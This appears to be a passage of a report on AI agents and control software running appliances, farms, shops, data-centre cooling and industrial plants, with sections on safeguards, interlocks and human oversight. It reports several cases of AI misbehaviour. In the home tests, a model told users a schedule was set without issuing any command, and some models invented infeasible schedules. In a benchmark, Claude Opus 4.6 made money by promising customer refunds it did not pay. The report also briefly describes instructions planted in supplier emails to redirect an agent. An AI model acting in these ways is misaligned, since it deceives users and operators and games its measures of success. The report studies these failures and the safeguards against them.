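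The researchers didn't randomly assign the methods to days. A regression that adjusted for outdoor temperature and the number of people estimated that the model saved 49.5 kilowatt-hours a day. That is hard to reconcile with the office's average use of 54.1 kilowatt-hours a day over the whole experiment. The sample was also small, with at most 30 working days split among three methods. Running the models cost up to $3.62 a day, the price of about 24 kilowatt-hours at the rate in the Indiana house trial, though newer models may be cheaper.

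The version without the floor plan sometimes switched off the heating in areas where people were sitting, because nobody there had sent a rating. The version with the plan detected them and left the heating on. Some of the difference between 48% and 35% may therefore be heat that people wanted but didn't ask for. The comfort score wouldn't show this because it leaves out areas where nobody sent a rating.

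### Scheduling a home's appliances

Jonah and colleagues tested five models on scheduling a washing machine, a dishwasher and an electric car charger on a British tariff whose price changes every half hour. The task had a known best answer, the cheapest schedule, which a conventional optimiser found in under a second. The researchers used archived prices from 12 days between April and June 2026 and didn't connect any appliances.

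The models did very well on ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the cheapest schedule in every run. The worst result came from Qwen-3, an open model from Alibaba, which once chose a schedule that cost more than twice as much as the cheapest.

The models differed in how well they handled requests with conflicting demands. In one test, the household could use no more than 9 kilowatts for these appliances. The charger takes 7.4 and the dishwasher 1.8, so those two can't run together. GPT-4o-mini, which had a perfect record on cost, exceeded the limit in every run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Over all 13 difficult scenarios, Claude respected the constraints in 92% of runs, Gemini in 86%, Qwen-3 in 72%, GPT-4o-mini in 65% and Llama-3.3 in 50%. When no schedule could meet the request, Qwen-3 invented one in 7 of its 12 runs and Llama-3.3 in 6 of 12.

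Claude and Gemini also failed one test in which a car had to be charged by 6:30. Both models stated the deadline correctly in their explanations but scheduled charging to start half an hour too late. A resident who read either explanation would have expected the car to be ready on time.

Telling the models that firm limits matter more than cost helped some of them. It raised Gemini's success rate from 33% to 100% when the user's instruction conflicted with the calendar. But Llama-3.3 got worse on several tests, and its success rate fell from 100% to 33% when the price service failed.

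Extra information also had mixed effects. A forecast of the home's solar power cut the bill by about 14 pence a day in overcast weather but raised it by about 15 pence on sunny days. Midday prices sometimes fell below zero on those sunny days, so the household would have earned more by taking power from the grid than by using its own.

### A wheat season in a new place

A learned policy can fail in conditions it wasn't trained on, and Kaushik and colleagues tested whether language models perform better there. They simulated a 241-day wheat season. Each day, the software could add water, add one of three fertilisers, or do nothing. The language-model agents used GPT-5.6 Luna with no training for the task. The learned policy was trained for about a million simulated steps, using only the weather from 2000 at one site near South Dakota.

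| | Same site and weather as the policy's training | Different site, weather and soil |
|---|---|---|
| Yield, learned policy | 5,976 kg/ha | 110 kg/ha |
| Yield, language-model agents | 4,152 kg/ha | 6,519 kg/ha |
| Irrigation, learned policy | 141 cm | 113 cm |
| Irrigation, language-model agents | 21 cm | 28.5 cm |

The second site used 1984 weather from a point in Belgium. The learned policy lost almost its entire crop there, while the agents grew more than either system had at the first site. At both sites, the agents used less than 28% as much water, and less than 28% as much of each fertiliser, as the learned policy.

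This result is stronger evidence about narrow training than about language models. A policy trained on only one year's weather can do well by memorising a schedule. Engineers can train on many years and places, and a policy trained that way would have been a fairer comparison. Conditions also changed only between runs, so the agents never had to notice a change during a season. The study does support the claim that a model with general knowledge of farming can start in an unfamiliar place and avoid disaster, which is useful where nobody has the data to train a policy.

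The learned policy applied nearly 1.5 metres of water at the first site, which suggests that its training reward penalised water use only lightly. If water and fertiliser were priced realistically, the gap there would be smaller and might reverse.

### Running a shop for months

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model searched the web for suppliers, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers in the office chat system. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

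The shop lost money. According to Anthropic's report that June, the model didn't take a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and customers talked it into discount codes. After someone questioned the discounts, it announced that it would end them, but it resumed them within days.

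In December 2025, Anthropic reported a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. The model could now see what each item had cost, and it had to look up prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic credited these required checks with much of the improvement, but it had changed the models, tools and procedures together, so the effect of each is unknown. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It approved far more requests for lenient treatment of customers than it refused, probably because it ran on the same kind of model as the agent it supervised.

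The newer models could still make bad agreements. They were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead until a colleague pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures.

Simulations can compare many models over a longer period. Andon Labs' first Vending-Bench, from early 2025, had models run a simulated vending machine. Even the best models sometimes failed because they misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and they rarely recovered. The failures didn't coincide with the point when the run's text outgrew the model's context window, so more memory alone wouldn't have prevented them.

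Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor benchmark, which simulates a full year, averages five runs per model, and adds difficulties such as suppliers who try to exploit the agent. Scores rose quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished the year with about $3,000 more than Opus 4.5, released a few months earlier. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 made some of its money by promising customers refunds and not paying them, which the benchmark rewards because it counts only the bank balance.

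In *MerchantBench*, eight models each ran a simulated online shop for 365 days, with products drawn from nearly 99,000 real listings. The effects of an order often appeared much later than the decision to place it. The best model finished with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. A few very successful people could have raised that average, but the gap is large and suggests that near-perfect results on a one-day schedule don't carry over to a year of connected decisions.

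### Which mistakes a check can catch

Some mistakes are visible in the action itself. Jonah and colleagues recommend placing a fixed program between the model and the appliances to check every schedule for length, deadline, calendar conflicts, power limit, and missing or duplicate entries. It would have caught the late car and the overloaded circuit. The check for missing entries matters because a model can report an action it never took. In one version of the test, where the model wrote its commands as free text for a program to pick out, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only half of its runs. In most of the failed runs with a single appliance, it issued no command but told the user that the schedule was in place.

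Other mistakes appear in some runs but not in others. In an early test for the office trial, Sawada and colleagues gave GPT-4 four room temperatures and asked how much to cool each room. The amounts followed a sensible order in only about 30% of attempts. One answer cooled a room at 19 °C more than a room at 23 °C, although the target was 22 °C. Asking several times and taking the most common answer helps if the errors are random. If a model is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of eleven answers is right about 92% of the time. But if the model misreads a deadline the same way every time, all eleven answers will agree and be wrong.

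An order that is too large but plausible is harder to catch. If the right order is 100 units and the cap is 200, a fixed program will pass an order for 150. Wrong notes saved by the model make this kind of mistake last. After one busy period, the stock model mistakenly recorded a lasting rise in demand, and it was still revising its forecasts to fit that rise several periods later. One remedy is to store the sales figures instead of the model's conclusion and use a statistical test to check whether demand has changed.

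Customers can also talk the model into small discounts that are each within its limits, so the shop needs a limit on the total, as with freight agents' deals. Messages written to trick the software are a harder problem, and how serious it is depends on what the model has permission to do.

Language models are too slow for the fastest equipment, but the delay matters little in homes and offices. The home agents took 7 to 28 seconds per request when they called programs directly, which makes no difference to a washing machine or to an office heating system that adjusts its settings every two hours.

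### Controller or coordinator of solvers

A model can act as the controller, choosing the quantity or setpoint itself, or as a coordinator, which interprets the request, supplies the estimates and leaves the calculation to a solver. In the home test, the model did not improve the calculation. Over a week of archived days, the cheapest agent's schedules cost £24.63, while those of a conventional optimiser that used only prices cost £24.62. A simple timer cost £51.27, so nearly all the saving came from optimising at all. The model helped by turning a sentence such as "the car must be ready before work" into a deadline that an optimiser can use. The grid studies also pointed to this division of labour, with the model interpreting requests and a solver doing the calculation.

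InventoryBench gives the strongest evidence for letting the model decide. When orders could be lost, the model scored 0.385 with the final say, while the rule using the model's estimates scored 0.218. But much of that gap comes from how the model and the rule were combined. The model could give the rule its estimates of the delivery time and of the average and spread of demand, but it couldn't report that an order was lost, so the rule kept counting it. If the model could also mark an order as lost, the rule would subtract 40 instead of 70 in the example at the start and reach 82 by itself. Nobody has published a test of that version, but where deliveries were reliable, the rule using the model's estimates scored highest.

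A coordinator can report only the things on its list, and no designer can foresee every event. A flooded warehouse or a supplier's bankruptcy may not fit any field. Kaushik and colleagues' farm is a similar case, because no ready-made solver existed for the new site. In such cases the model's judgement is useful, within limits on what it can do in a day.

The coordinator is also cheaper when there are many decisions. The home agents cost between 0.13 and 4.9 US cents per successful schedule. Alibaba's learned policy handles about a million product-warehouse combinations and saves an estimated $1.8 million. Calling a model daily for each combination at the home agents' prices would cost roughly $0.5 million to $18 million a year. A company could instead run the rule for every product and call the model only for exceptions, such as an overdue delivery or an email from a supplier.

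## Limits between the software and the equipment

A chiller cools water to whatever setpoint it receives, whether the number came from a well-trained policy, a faulty one or an intruder. Engineers therefore put barriers between the software and the machinery to check each command, regardless of its source. The table lists these barriers in the order a command reaches them, with invented figures.

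| Barrier | Chilled-water plant | Stock ordering | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range limit | Water between 6 and 10 °C | At most 200 units per order | A generator stays between its lowest and highest output |
| Rate limit | At most 0.5 °C per step | At most twice last week's order | A generator changes by at most 5 megawatts a minute |
| Feasibility check | The plant can still meet the demand for cooling | The goods fit in the warehouse | The grid survives the loss of any one line |
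| Interlock | The chiller can't start until water flows through it | None | A breaker can't close while the voltages on its two sides differ too much |
| Independent safety system | A pressure switch stops the compressor | None, though staff can refuse a delivery | A relay disconnects a line with a short circuit |
| Fallback controller | The building's old rules | A fixed base-stock rule | The conventional dispatch program |

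No physical barrier stops ordering software from buying 200 units too many, because the supplier will fill the order. Caps on its orders therefore matter more than caps on a boiler.

### Turning a request into a command

Suppose the software asks for chilled water at 11 °C. The permitted range is 6 to 10 °C, the largest change per step is 0.5 °C, and the present setpoint is 7.5 °C. The range limit would allow 10 °C, but the rate limit allows only 7.0 to 8.0 °C, so the plant receives 8.0 °C. In symbols,

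$$u_{sent} = \max\left(u_{min},\ u_{now} - \Delta,\ \min(u_{max},\ u_{now} + \Delta,\ u_{asked})\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest permitted change. If the software keeps asking for 11 °C, the setpoint climbs by half a degree each time and reaches 10 °C with the fifth command. With a command every five minutes, that is 20 minutes after the first one, which gives someone a chance to notice.

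In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues limited the range of settings the software could choose for the fans and water valves of a large Google data centre, and how much it could change them at each step. They took the ranges from past records, and where no records exist, they advise starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually. They capped the size of each change because large changes may wear out the hardware. These limits allowed them to let the software try random settings for three hours on a working server floor to learn how the temperatures responded.

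For several settings at once, the general rule is to send the permitted action nearest to the proposed one:

$$a_{sent} = \arg\min_{a' \in A} \lVert a' - a \rVert$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action, $A$ is the set of permitted actions, and the bars stand for the distance between two actions. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) sets out this rule for data centres. With one setting, the rule gives 8.0 °C again.

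When there are two settings, the nearest feasible pair depends on the units. The cooling that a plant delivers, in kilowatts, is about 4.2 times the water flow in litres a second times the difference between the return and supply water temperatures. If the water returns at 13 °C and the software requests a supply temperature of 8 °C and a flow of 24 litres a second, the plant would deliver 504 kilowatts. If the building needs 588 kilowatts, the request fails the feasibility check. The formula then lowers the supply temperature to about 7.2 °C and barely changes the flow. If the engineer had entered the flow in cubic metres a second, the same formula would have left the temperature unchanged and raised the flow to 28 litres a second. The first correction increases the load on the chiller, while the second increases the load on the pumps. Dividing each setting by its permitted range before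 measuring the distance removes this dependence on units.

In their chiller trials, Luo and colleagues generated only combinations of actions that met all 59 limits on the software, so none needed correcting. At one site the chillers' range was about 4.4 to 11.1 °C, so a request for 11 °C would have been allowed. A limit copied from another plant may be too high or too low.

Hard limits seem to work better than training a policy to avoid bad actions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports that correcting a policy's actions after it chose them led to far fewer temperature violations than penalising violations during training, and still saved a substantial amount of power. The corrected policy had also started by imitating an existing controller, which may account for part of the difference.

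Correcting a request can hide a fault, though. A program that works in Fahrenheit might request 46, meaning about 7.8 °C. The limiter treats this as 46 °C and sends 8.0, which looks sensible, then 8.5, and eventually holds the water at 10 °C. The system should therefore record every request it changes, and hand over to the fallback controller after several requests far out of range in a row. A learning program also has to store the 8.0 °C that the plant received instead of the request, or it will learn the wrong effect for water at 46 °C.

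### Interlocks, safety systems and fallback

A feasibility check relies on a model and sensor readings, so it can approve a harmful command when either is wrong. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that their software's actions stayed within set limits, but not that results such as water temperature did, because the weather and earlier commands also affect those results.

Interlocks use simpler conditions. If a chiller starts when the water inside it isn't flowing, the water can freeze and burst the tubes. A flow switch therefore keeps the chiller off until water is flowing, even if an operator requests a start.

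Industrial plants usually add a safety system with its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves. Its value depends on that separation. Suppose a control system lets the pressure in a vessel rise too far once in ten years, and the safety system fails to act one time in a hundred. If the two fail independently, the vessel bursts about once in a thousand years. If they share a pressure sensor, and faults in that sensor cause half of the control failures, each of those faults disables both systems and the vessel bursts about once in 20 years.

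A fallback controller has to run the plant, so a rule for stopping isn't enough. Switching everything off would ruin a data centre within minutes. On an offshore oil installation, Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy writes in POWER, pumps and compressors must stop and restart in a precise order, and one mistake can mean a week of lost production.

In the chiller trials, the existing rules controlled the plant until an operator of the building management system turned on a switch that let it follow the new software's recommendations. Control returned to the old rules automatically if the software broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce a command. The developers and Trane, the equipment maker, could each switch the software off at any time, but only Trane could switch it on again. The old rules also ran the plant on alternate days, which regularly confirmed that the fallback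 worked. By contrast, a fallback that nobody has used for two years may contain settings for a pump that the owner has since replaced.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built software that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. It cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Operators learned useful practices from it, such as spreading the work across more machines, but told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly at several sites.

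Every five minutes, cloud software read thousands of sensors, used neural networks to choose the best permitted combination of settings, and sent those settings to the site. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards.

| When it works | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Before sending a command | The software discards actions whose effects it can't predict with confidence |
| Before carrying it out | The software checks the operators' list of limits, and the local control system then checks its own list |
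| All the time | Monitoring for broken limits; constant communication between the cloud and the site |
| After a fault | Automatic switch to a neutral state; a smooth transfer that prevents sudden changes; the site's ordinary rules as backup |
| Whenever an operator chooses | Human override, which takes precedence over any action by the software |

A smooth transfer matters because two controllers may have very different settings when one replaces the other. If the software has the water at 9.5 °C and the old rules set it to 7 °C, an instant switch could start an extra chiller at full power.

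Google also limited the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. The energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to over 80 million. Other causes can't be ruled out, because the sites were compared only with their own past performance. If cooling takes a tenth of a data centre's electricity, a 30% saving on cooling cuts total use by 3%.

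Tests against stronger baselines have found smaller savings. Lazic and colleagues compared a day of their controller with a week of the existing PID controllers on the server floor, under similar conditions. They estimated that their controller could save about 9% of floor-cooling costs, but say that a precise figure would need longer experiments. The old controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were less busy. In chiller trials against newly tuned rules, Luo and colleagues found savings of 9% and 13%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre, which Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 for a policy trained on past records.

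Researchers disagree about whether Google's data-centre controller used reinforcement learning or predictive control, but the safeguards would be the same either way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source showing that it wasn't predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of them at DeepMind and Google, say the core of their reinforcement-learning method is similar to the one used in Google's data centres.

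### From a simulator to a live plant

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for the liquid cooling of supercomputers, describes a common plan for introducing such software. Developers train the policy and build its safety limits in a simulator, then test it with real control hardware. Next, they run it in shadow mode, in which the software computes commands from live data but the system only logs them and compares them with the existing controller's. They then move it into production in phases. *LC-Opt* proposes this plan but hasn't carried it through.

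Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, describes taking similar steps with the chemical company JSR at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The software controlled two valves on a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling point. Operators had always set these valves by hand, because conventional controllers couldn't cope when rain or snow suddenly changed the air temperature. Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained a policy on it. The team checked the policy against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They then used live data to check whether control was stable, the product met its specification, and veteran operators were satisfied with the software's instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators typed the proposed valve settings into the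 control system themselves during the live test.

The software then ran the valves for 35 days in January and February 2022, with the existing interlocks in place and a prepared response to any malfunction. During the test, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the software, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The whole project took a year and a half. Yokogawa says the plant still uses the system and has cut its steam use by 40%, but doesn't say what it compared to get that figure.

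Shadow mode can find missing readings, mixed-up units and commands outside the limits, but it can't measure savings or comfort. If the old controller holds the water at 7 °C and the new software would have chosen 9 °C, the log contains no record of how the rooms would have felt with the warmer water. Savings and comfort can be measured if operators enter the software's commands by hand, but the work this took led Google's operators to ask for automation.

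The length of a live test limits what it can prove. After 35 days without a fault, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the chance of a fault is below about 8% a day, or one fault every 12 days. A year without a fault would lower that limit to about one every four months. The test in Yokkaichi also took place in winter, so it provided no evidence about summer, and in April 2022 the plant began using a revised policy, so engineers had to start building up a record again.

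Engineers give the software more authority in steps, for example starting with one chiller during staffed hours, then one chiller at night, then the whole plant. It helps to write down beforehand what would stop the next step, such as the software handing control back to the fallback controller twice in a week. Otherwise, after three months of good savings, people will find reasons to overlook the second hand-back.

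### Agents at a Saudi gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) reports the same approach at a larger site, the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. The plant removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw natural gas by washing it with a chemical called an amine, then heats the amine with steam to drive off the impurities for reuse of the amine. Too little amine or steam leaves impurities in the gas, and too much wastes energy.

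Several coordinated agents, trained by reinforcement learning, now control this process directly. Yokogawa trained and evaluated them on a simulator of the plant, then introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process. It connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would apply to their commands. Engineer Live's *AI agency* says those safety and interlock functions "remained fully intact".

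Yokogawa reported early results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, around 5% less power use, and far fewer manual interventions. At the time, it said a detailed evaluation was still under way. These figures are a vendor's preliminary claim, because the announcement gives no baseline or trial length and the Engineer Live article repeats the same numbers.

Leaving the interlocks alone is sound, since engineers have already tested them and the agents can't change them, but it doesn't keep the risk constant. In the earlier example, a pressure problem arose once in ten years and the safety system failed one time in a hundred, so the vessel would burst about once in a thousand years. An optimiser that saves energy by running closer to the limit might cause a pressure problem every year. The vessel would then burst about once in a century, even though the safety system was as reliable as before.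 Engineers can watch for this by counting how often each interlock acts before and after the new software starts. Neither account of Fadhili includes such a count.

AI functions are also becoming a standard part of the control system. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version with built-in AI estimation and support for AI control, on sale from 19 November 2026. Having these functions built in makes it easier to install an agent without a long project like the one in Yokkaichi, and also to skip the steps that made that project long.

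### Commands that are permitted and wrong

A fixed limit works best for blocking commands that are always bad. Chilled water at 9.5 °C is fine on a cool morning but may remove too little moisture from the air on a humid afternoon, and the limiter allows it both times. Narrowing the range to 6 to 8 °C would fix the afternoon problem but waste energy every morning. A limit that varies with humidity is better, although it depends on one more sensor being accurate.

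Some damage builds up from commands that are individually harmless. Luo and colleagues let chillers turn on and off at most once every two hours, which still permits 12 starts a day. If a chiller's motor lasts for 20,000 starts, it would last 27 years at two starts a day but less than five at 12. The energy meter would show a saving throughout. A monthly limit on starts would prevent this, as would adding the cost of each start to the software's objective.

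Equipment also changes after engineers set its limits. Scale and dirt reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years. If a building has three chillers and two of them could each deliver 1,400 kilowatts when new, a rule might allow the third to stop whenever demand is below 2,700. After losing 10% of their capacity, the two can deliver only 2,520. At a demand of 2,650, the rule still lets the third chiller stop, and if it does, the building slowly warms.

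In the plant that Luo and colleagues describe, the water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7.2 °C). The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, and the software learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which the pipe's sensor showed as 45 °F. They present this as a successful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, but it is one only if the pipe's sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was right, the water was above the limit even though every check showed it within the limit.

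Limits can also be too tight. The building managers had never had to write down all their constraints so exactly, and some of them conflicted, leaving the software with no permitted action. The old rule-based controller sometimes took actions that the new software's limits forbade, and some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Trane and the researchers had to relax these limits one by one. The record for each limit should therefore include the reason for it, the person responsible and the date of the last review, so that someone revisits it after a chiller is cleaned or a sensor replaced.

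### Deliberate interference

An intruder can cause harm without sending any command. If someone falsifies a room's temperature readings to be three degrees too low, the heating software will make the room three degrees too warm, and every command it sends will be within its limits. Comparing sensors won't reveal this if the intruder has falsified them all, but a safety system with its own sensors, on wiring that the intruder can't reach, will still measure the true temperature.

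Attackers can also manipulate an agent that uses a language model through the text it reads. A supplier's email or its attachment may contain instructions for the agent to treat an order as urgent or send the goods elsewhere. Models can't reliably distinguish the information in a document from instructions planted there. Wording the agent's own instructions more carefully reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

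Some controllers can also be reached directly from the internet. An installer may have connected a building's heating controller for remote maintenance and left the factory password in place, and many older devices carry out any correctly formatted command. An intruder who reaches the controller this way bypasses the optimiser and every limit built into it.

Where a limit is enforced therefore matters as much as its value. If the range check runs on the same server as the optimiser, anyone who takes over that server can delete the check. In Google's design, an intruder who controlled the cloud software would still be constrained by the local system's own list of limits. An interlock wired into the chiller would still work even if the intruder also controlled the local system. A limit is safest in the lowest-level device that can enforce it, set up so that changing it requires a physical key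 or a visit to the site.

Separate networks keep an intruder who gets into the office network, for example with a stolen email password, from reaching the machinery. A read-only link can still supply the planning software with data, which is enough for advisory mode. The strictest kind is a hardware device that physically can't carry anything back to the equipment. Closed-loop control needs a return path, which engineers can keep narrow. A gateway might accept one water temperature setpoint every five minutes and discard everything else. An intruder who took over the planner could then make the water too warm or too cold within the allowed limits, but couldn't change those limits or stop the pumps.

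The principle of least authority also applies to software that handles text. The model that reads suppliers' emails can fill in a form with a product, a quantity and a date, and a conventional program can check the form against the caps. The model needs no access to bank details, delivery addresses or the caps. An instruction planted in an email could still produce a false date or an order near the cap, but that would do much less harm than a redirected lorry.

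When the defences fail, staff have to disconnect the software and run the plant by hand, which works only if they have practised. Suppose servers begin to shut down 12 minutes after a data centre loses its cooling. If staff need 25 minutes to find the manual valves and start the pumps in the right order, they will be too late to prevent the shutdown. A drill would reveal this while the software is still ready to take over again.

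## People who approve, override and take over

A fixed limit can let through an order that is plausible but too large, and no interlock responds to news that a supplier has gone bankrupt. Owners rely on people to catch what these controls miss. They usually call this human oversight, which covers three different jobs: approving an agent's actions, overriding them and taking over from the agent.

An approver checks each action before it takes effect, as a manager does when reading a milk order before sending it. A supervisor lets the software act, watches the results and steps in if something looks wrong. A person who takes over operates the equipment after the software has failed. Approvers tend to run out of time, supervisors may get no sign of trouble, and people who take over may be out of practice.

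### Ten seconds for each order

Suppose a retailer reorders a million combinations of product and warehouse, about as many as Alibaba's DeepStock policy handles, and a person spends ten seconds approving each one:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \text{ seconds}}{3{,}600} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ hours}$$

If a retailer's reorder contains a million orders and a person spends ten seconds approving each one, the work takes about 2,800 hours, or a full working day for about 350 people. Laws that require human oversight don't provide the staff to do it. Ten seconds is barely enough to read the product's name, the stock and the quantity. An approver would also have to check delivery dates to notice, for example, that 30 of the units on order should have arrived days ago. The California analysts who review requests to take power equipment out of service spend about three and a half minutes on each.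 At that pace, a million orders would take 58,000 hours.

Most approval checks find no mistake. If one order in a thousand is badly wrong, an approver who checks 360 an hour sees a bad one about every three hours, and will probably miss some of them. If approvers catch half, the retailer pays for 2,000 checks, or 5.6 hours of work, per mistake caught. At £20 an hour that costs about £111, which is worth paying if a typical mistake costs £5,000 but not if it costs £30.

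*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) gives two examples of what can happen when nobody checks the prices software sets. Software that tracked competitors' prices listed a textbook at $23 million, and an error that priced thousands of products at £0.01 cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who looked at those prices would have stopped them, but so would a minimum and a maximum price. Human review is more useful for decisions that look normal but are wrong for a reason the software has no data about.

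### When buyers overruled the software

A US retailer of replacement car parts wanted to know whether its buyers had such reasons for overriding its software. The software flagged parts that sold badly for removal from stores, and the buyers rejected more than half of its choices. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a 12-month trial in which the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University, where Kushwaha teaches.

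Stores that followed buyers' overrides of the software were 5.77% less profitable. The overrides raised profit by more than 23% on parts that were new to the market, but they lowered it overall because most car parts are older ones with steady or falling sales. If new parts earned a tenth of the profit, for example, the overrides must have lowered profit on everything else by about 9%. A company with those figures could earn about 2.3% more than with the software alone by letting buyers override it only on new parts.

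Buyers probably did better on new parts because they could talk to suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealers do the repairs and get parts directly from the manufacturer, so an independent retailer has no sales history for those parts. The parts makers can see which ones are selling, and buyers told the researchers that they often spoke with suppliers. This explanation is much less certain than the profit figures because it rests on interviews, while the figures come from random assignment.

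FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of one product category at a car-parts retailer, where managers overrode the software's stocking advice about 48% of the time. In 38% of all decisions they overrode it when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they left it alone when they could have improved on it. About 10 of every 48 overrides were right, so a good override would have to gain, on average, nearly four times what a bad one lost for overriding to break even. The managers overrode the software almost as often when it was right (about 47% of the time) as when it was wrong (about 50%).

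Some of the bad overrides came from pressure by store owners rather than poor judgement. Managers were no more likely to override the software for independently owned stores than for company-owned ones, but 37% of their overrides at independent stores reduced the stock, compared with 7% at company-owned stores. Independent owners watched their cash more closely and saw the software as a way to sell them more parts. Managers went along with them, and the stores went without parts that would probably have sold.

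### Managers who order for their own shop

Shop managers have information that a buyer at head office lacks, since they can see the shelves and the street. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) worked with a chain that installed software to recommend orders in some stores but not others. The software used only a moving average of past sales, and managers could change its recommendations. Service levels rose by 2.9% with no extra stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time a day on ordering. Managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the software recommended, because they expected an increase in demand that it had not yet detected, and they tended to wait before ordering slow sellers.

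These figures measure the software and its managers together, so they don't show how much the overrides added. A simple moving average also leaves managers more to correct than a better forecast would.

Another field study, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, found that managers used their discretion badly. They put off orders that the software recommended, rushed to order when it recommended nothing, and increased the quantities when they did follow it. They complied least when the software was most accurate and most when it was least accurate, which the study calls a "compliance trap". This is probably because managers trust themselves when demand is steady and ordering seems easy, which is also when the software is most accurate. The car-parts managers in the FM magazine study varied their overrides in the right direction, but only slightly. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a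 brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise a rate of 48% to about 50%.

Some overrides that look like mistakes reflect a cost the software leaves out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* analysed 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets, where managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. The ordering software counted the cost of holding stock but not the work of unpacking and shelving it. The researchers built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock.

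Company planners also adjust forecasts. Baek and colleagues cite a study of four supply-chain companies in which small adjustments tended to make forecasts worse and large ones tended to improve them. A manager who changes an order from 52 to 55 may be acting on a hunch, while one who changes it to 150 probably has a specific reason, such as a street festival. A company could ignore changes of less than 10% and save its managers the time spent making them.

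People may also resist software that doesn't use their input. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment at a drinks vending-machine business. Workers were reluctant to follow the software's advice on which products to stock, but were more willing when it took their own forecasts into account.

### Alibaba removes the override

Alibaba's buyers used to receive recommendations that they could ignore. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system whose orders were final. It ran alongside human buyers on Alibaba's retail platform Tmall from August 2020 to November 2021, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. The system had fewer stockouts than the human buyers and held less stock.

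The difference was most striking during the Covid lockdowns. Buyers placed larger orders, yet their products sold out more often. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, explains that an order of twice the usual size might, for example, take 30% longer to arrive and come 20% short. Suppose a product sells 20 units a day, and a buyer who normally orders 80 for delivery in four days panics and orders 160. The supplier sends 128, after 5.2 days. If the shop had enough stock for four days, its shelf is empty for more than a day before the order arrives. When every retailer does this, suppliers see a surge in orders far bigger than the rise in customer demand, which is known as the bullwhip effect. Alibaba's software had learned how suppliers respond to large orders, so it ordered less.

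The researchers estimated that the better of two versions of the software would add $31 million a year to profit on goods with sales of $10 million a day, or about 0.85% of sales. This is weaker evidence than the car-parts trial, because three of the four researchers worked at Alibaba and neither account describes randomly assigning products to buyers and software. The software did best on slow-moving goods such as toilet brushes, which buyers had little time for because one person might be responsible for thousands of products.

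Alibaba kept its buyers, but by the end of the study, software was ordering more than half of Tmall's products, including all the slow-moving ones, and each buyer had about 70% fewer products to manage. Buyers still dealt with suppliers, who may share inside information, and with products whose prices and promotions change often.

Together, the studies suggest that people did well when they had information that wasn't in the software's data, such as a supplier's account of early sales, a sense of what was about to happen in the neighbourhood, or the amount of work a delivery creates. When they looked at the same sales figures as the software and reached a different conclusion, they usually did worse. Outside information isn't always enough, though. The buyers in the lockdowns knew about the crisis from the news and overreacted.

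### A classroom experiment on who decides

Baek and colleagues also tested people on InventoryBench, the set of ordering problems on which language models and a classical rule each did well in different conditions. After registering their hypotheses, they had 69 volunteers play an ordering game with three products, using three arrangements in a random order. Not everyone finished, which left 187 games. Scores are profit as a share of the best possible.

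| Who sets the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the rule's recommendation | 0.466 |
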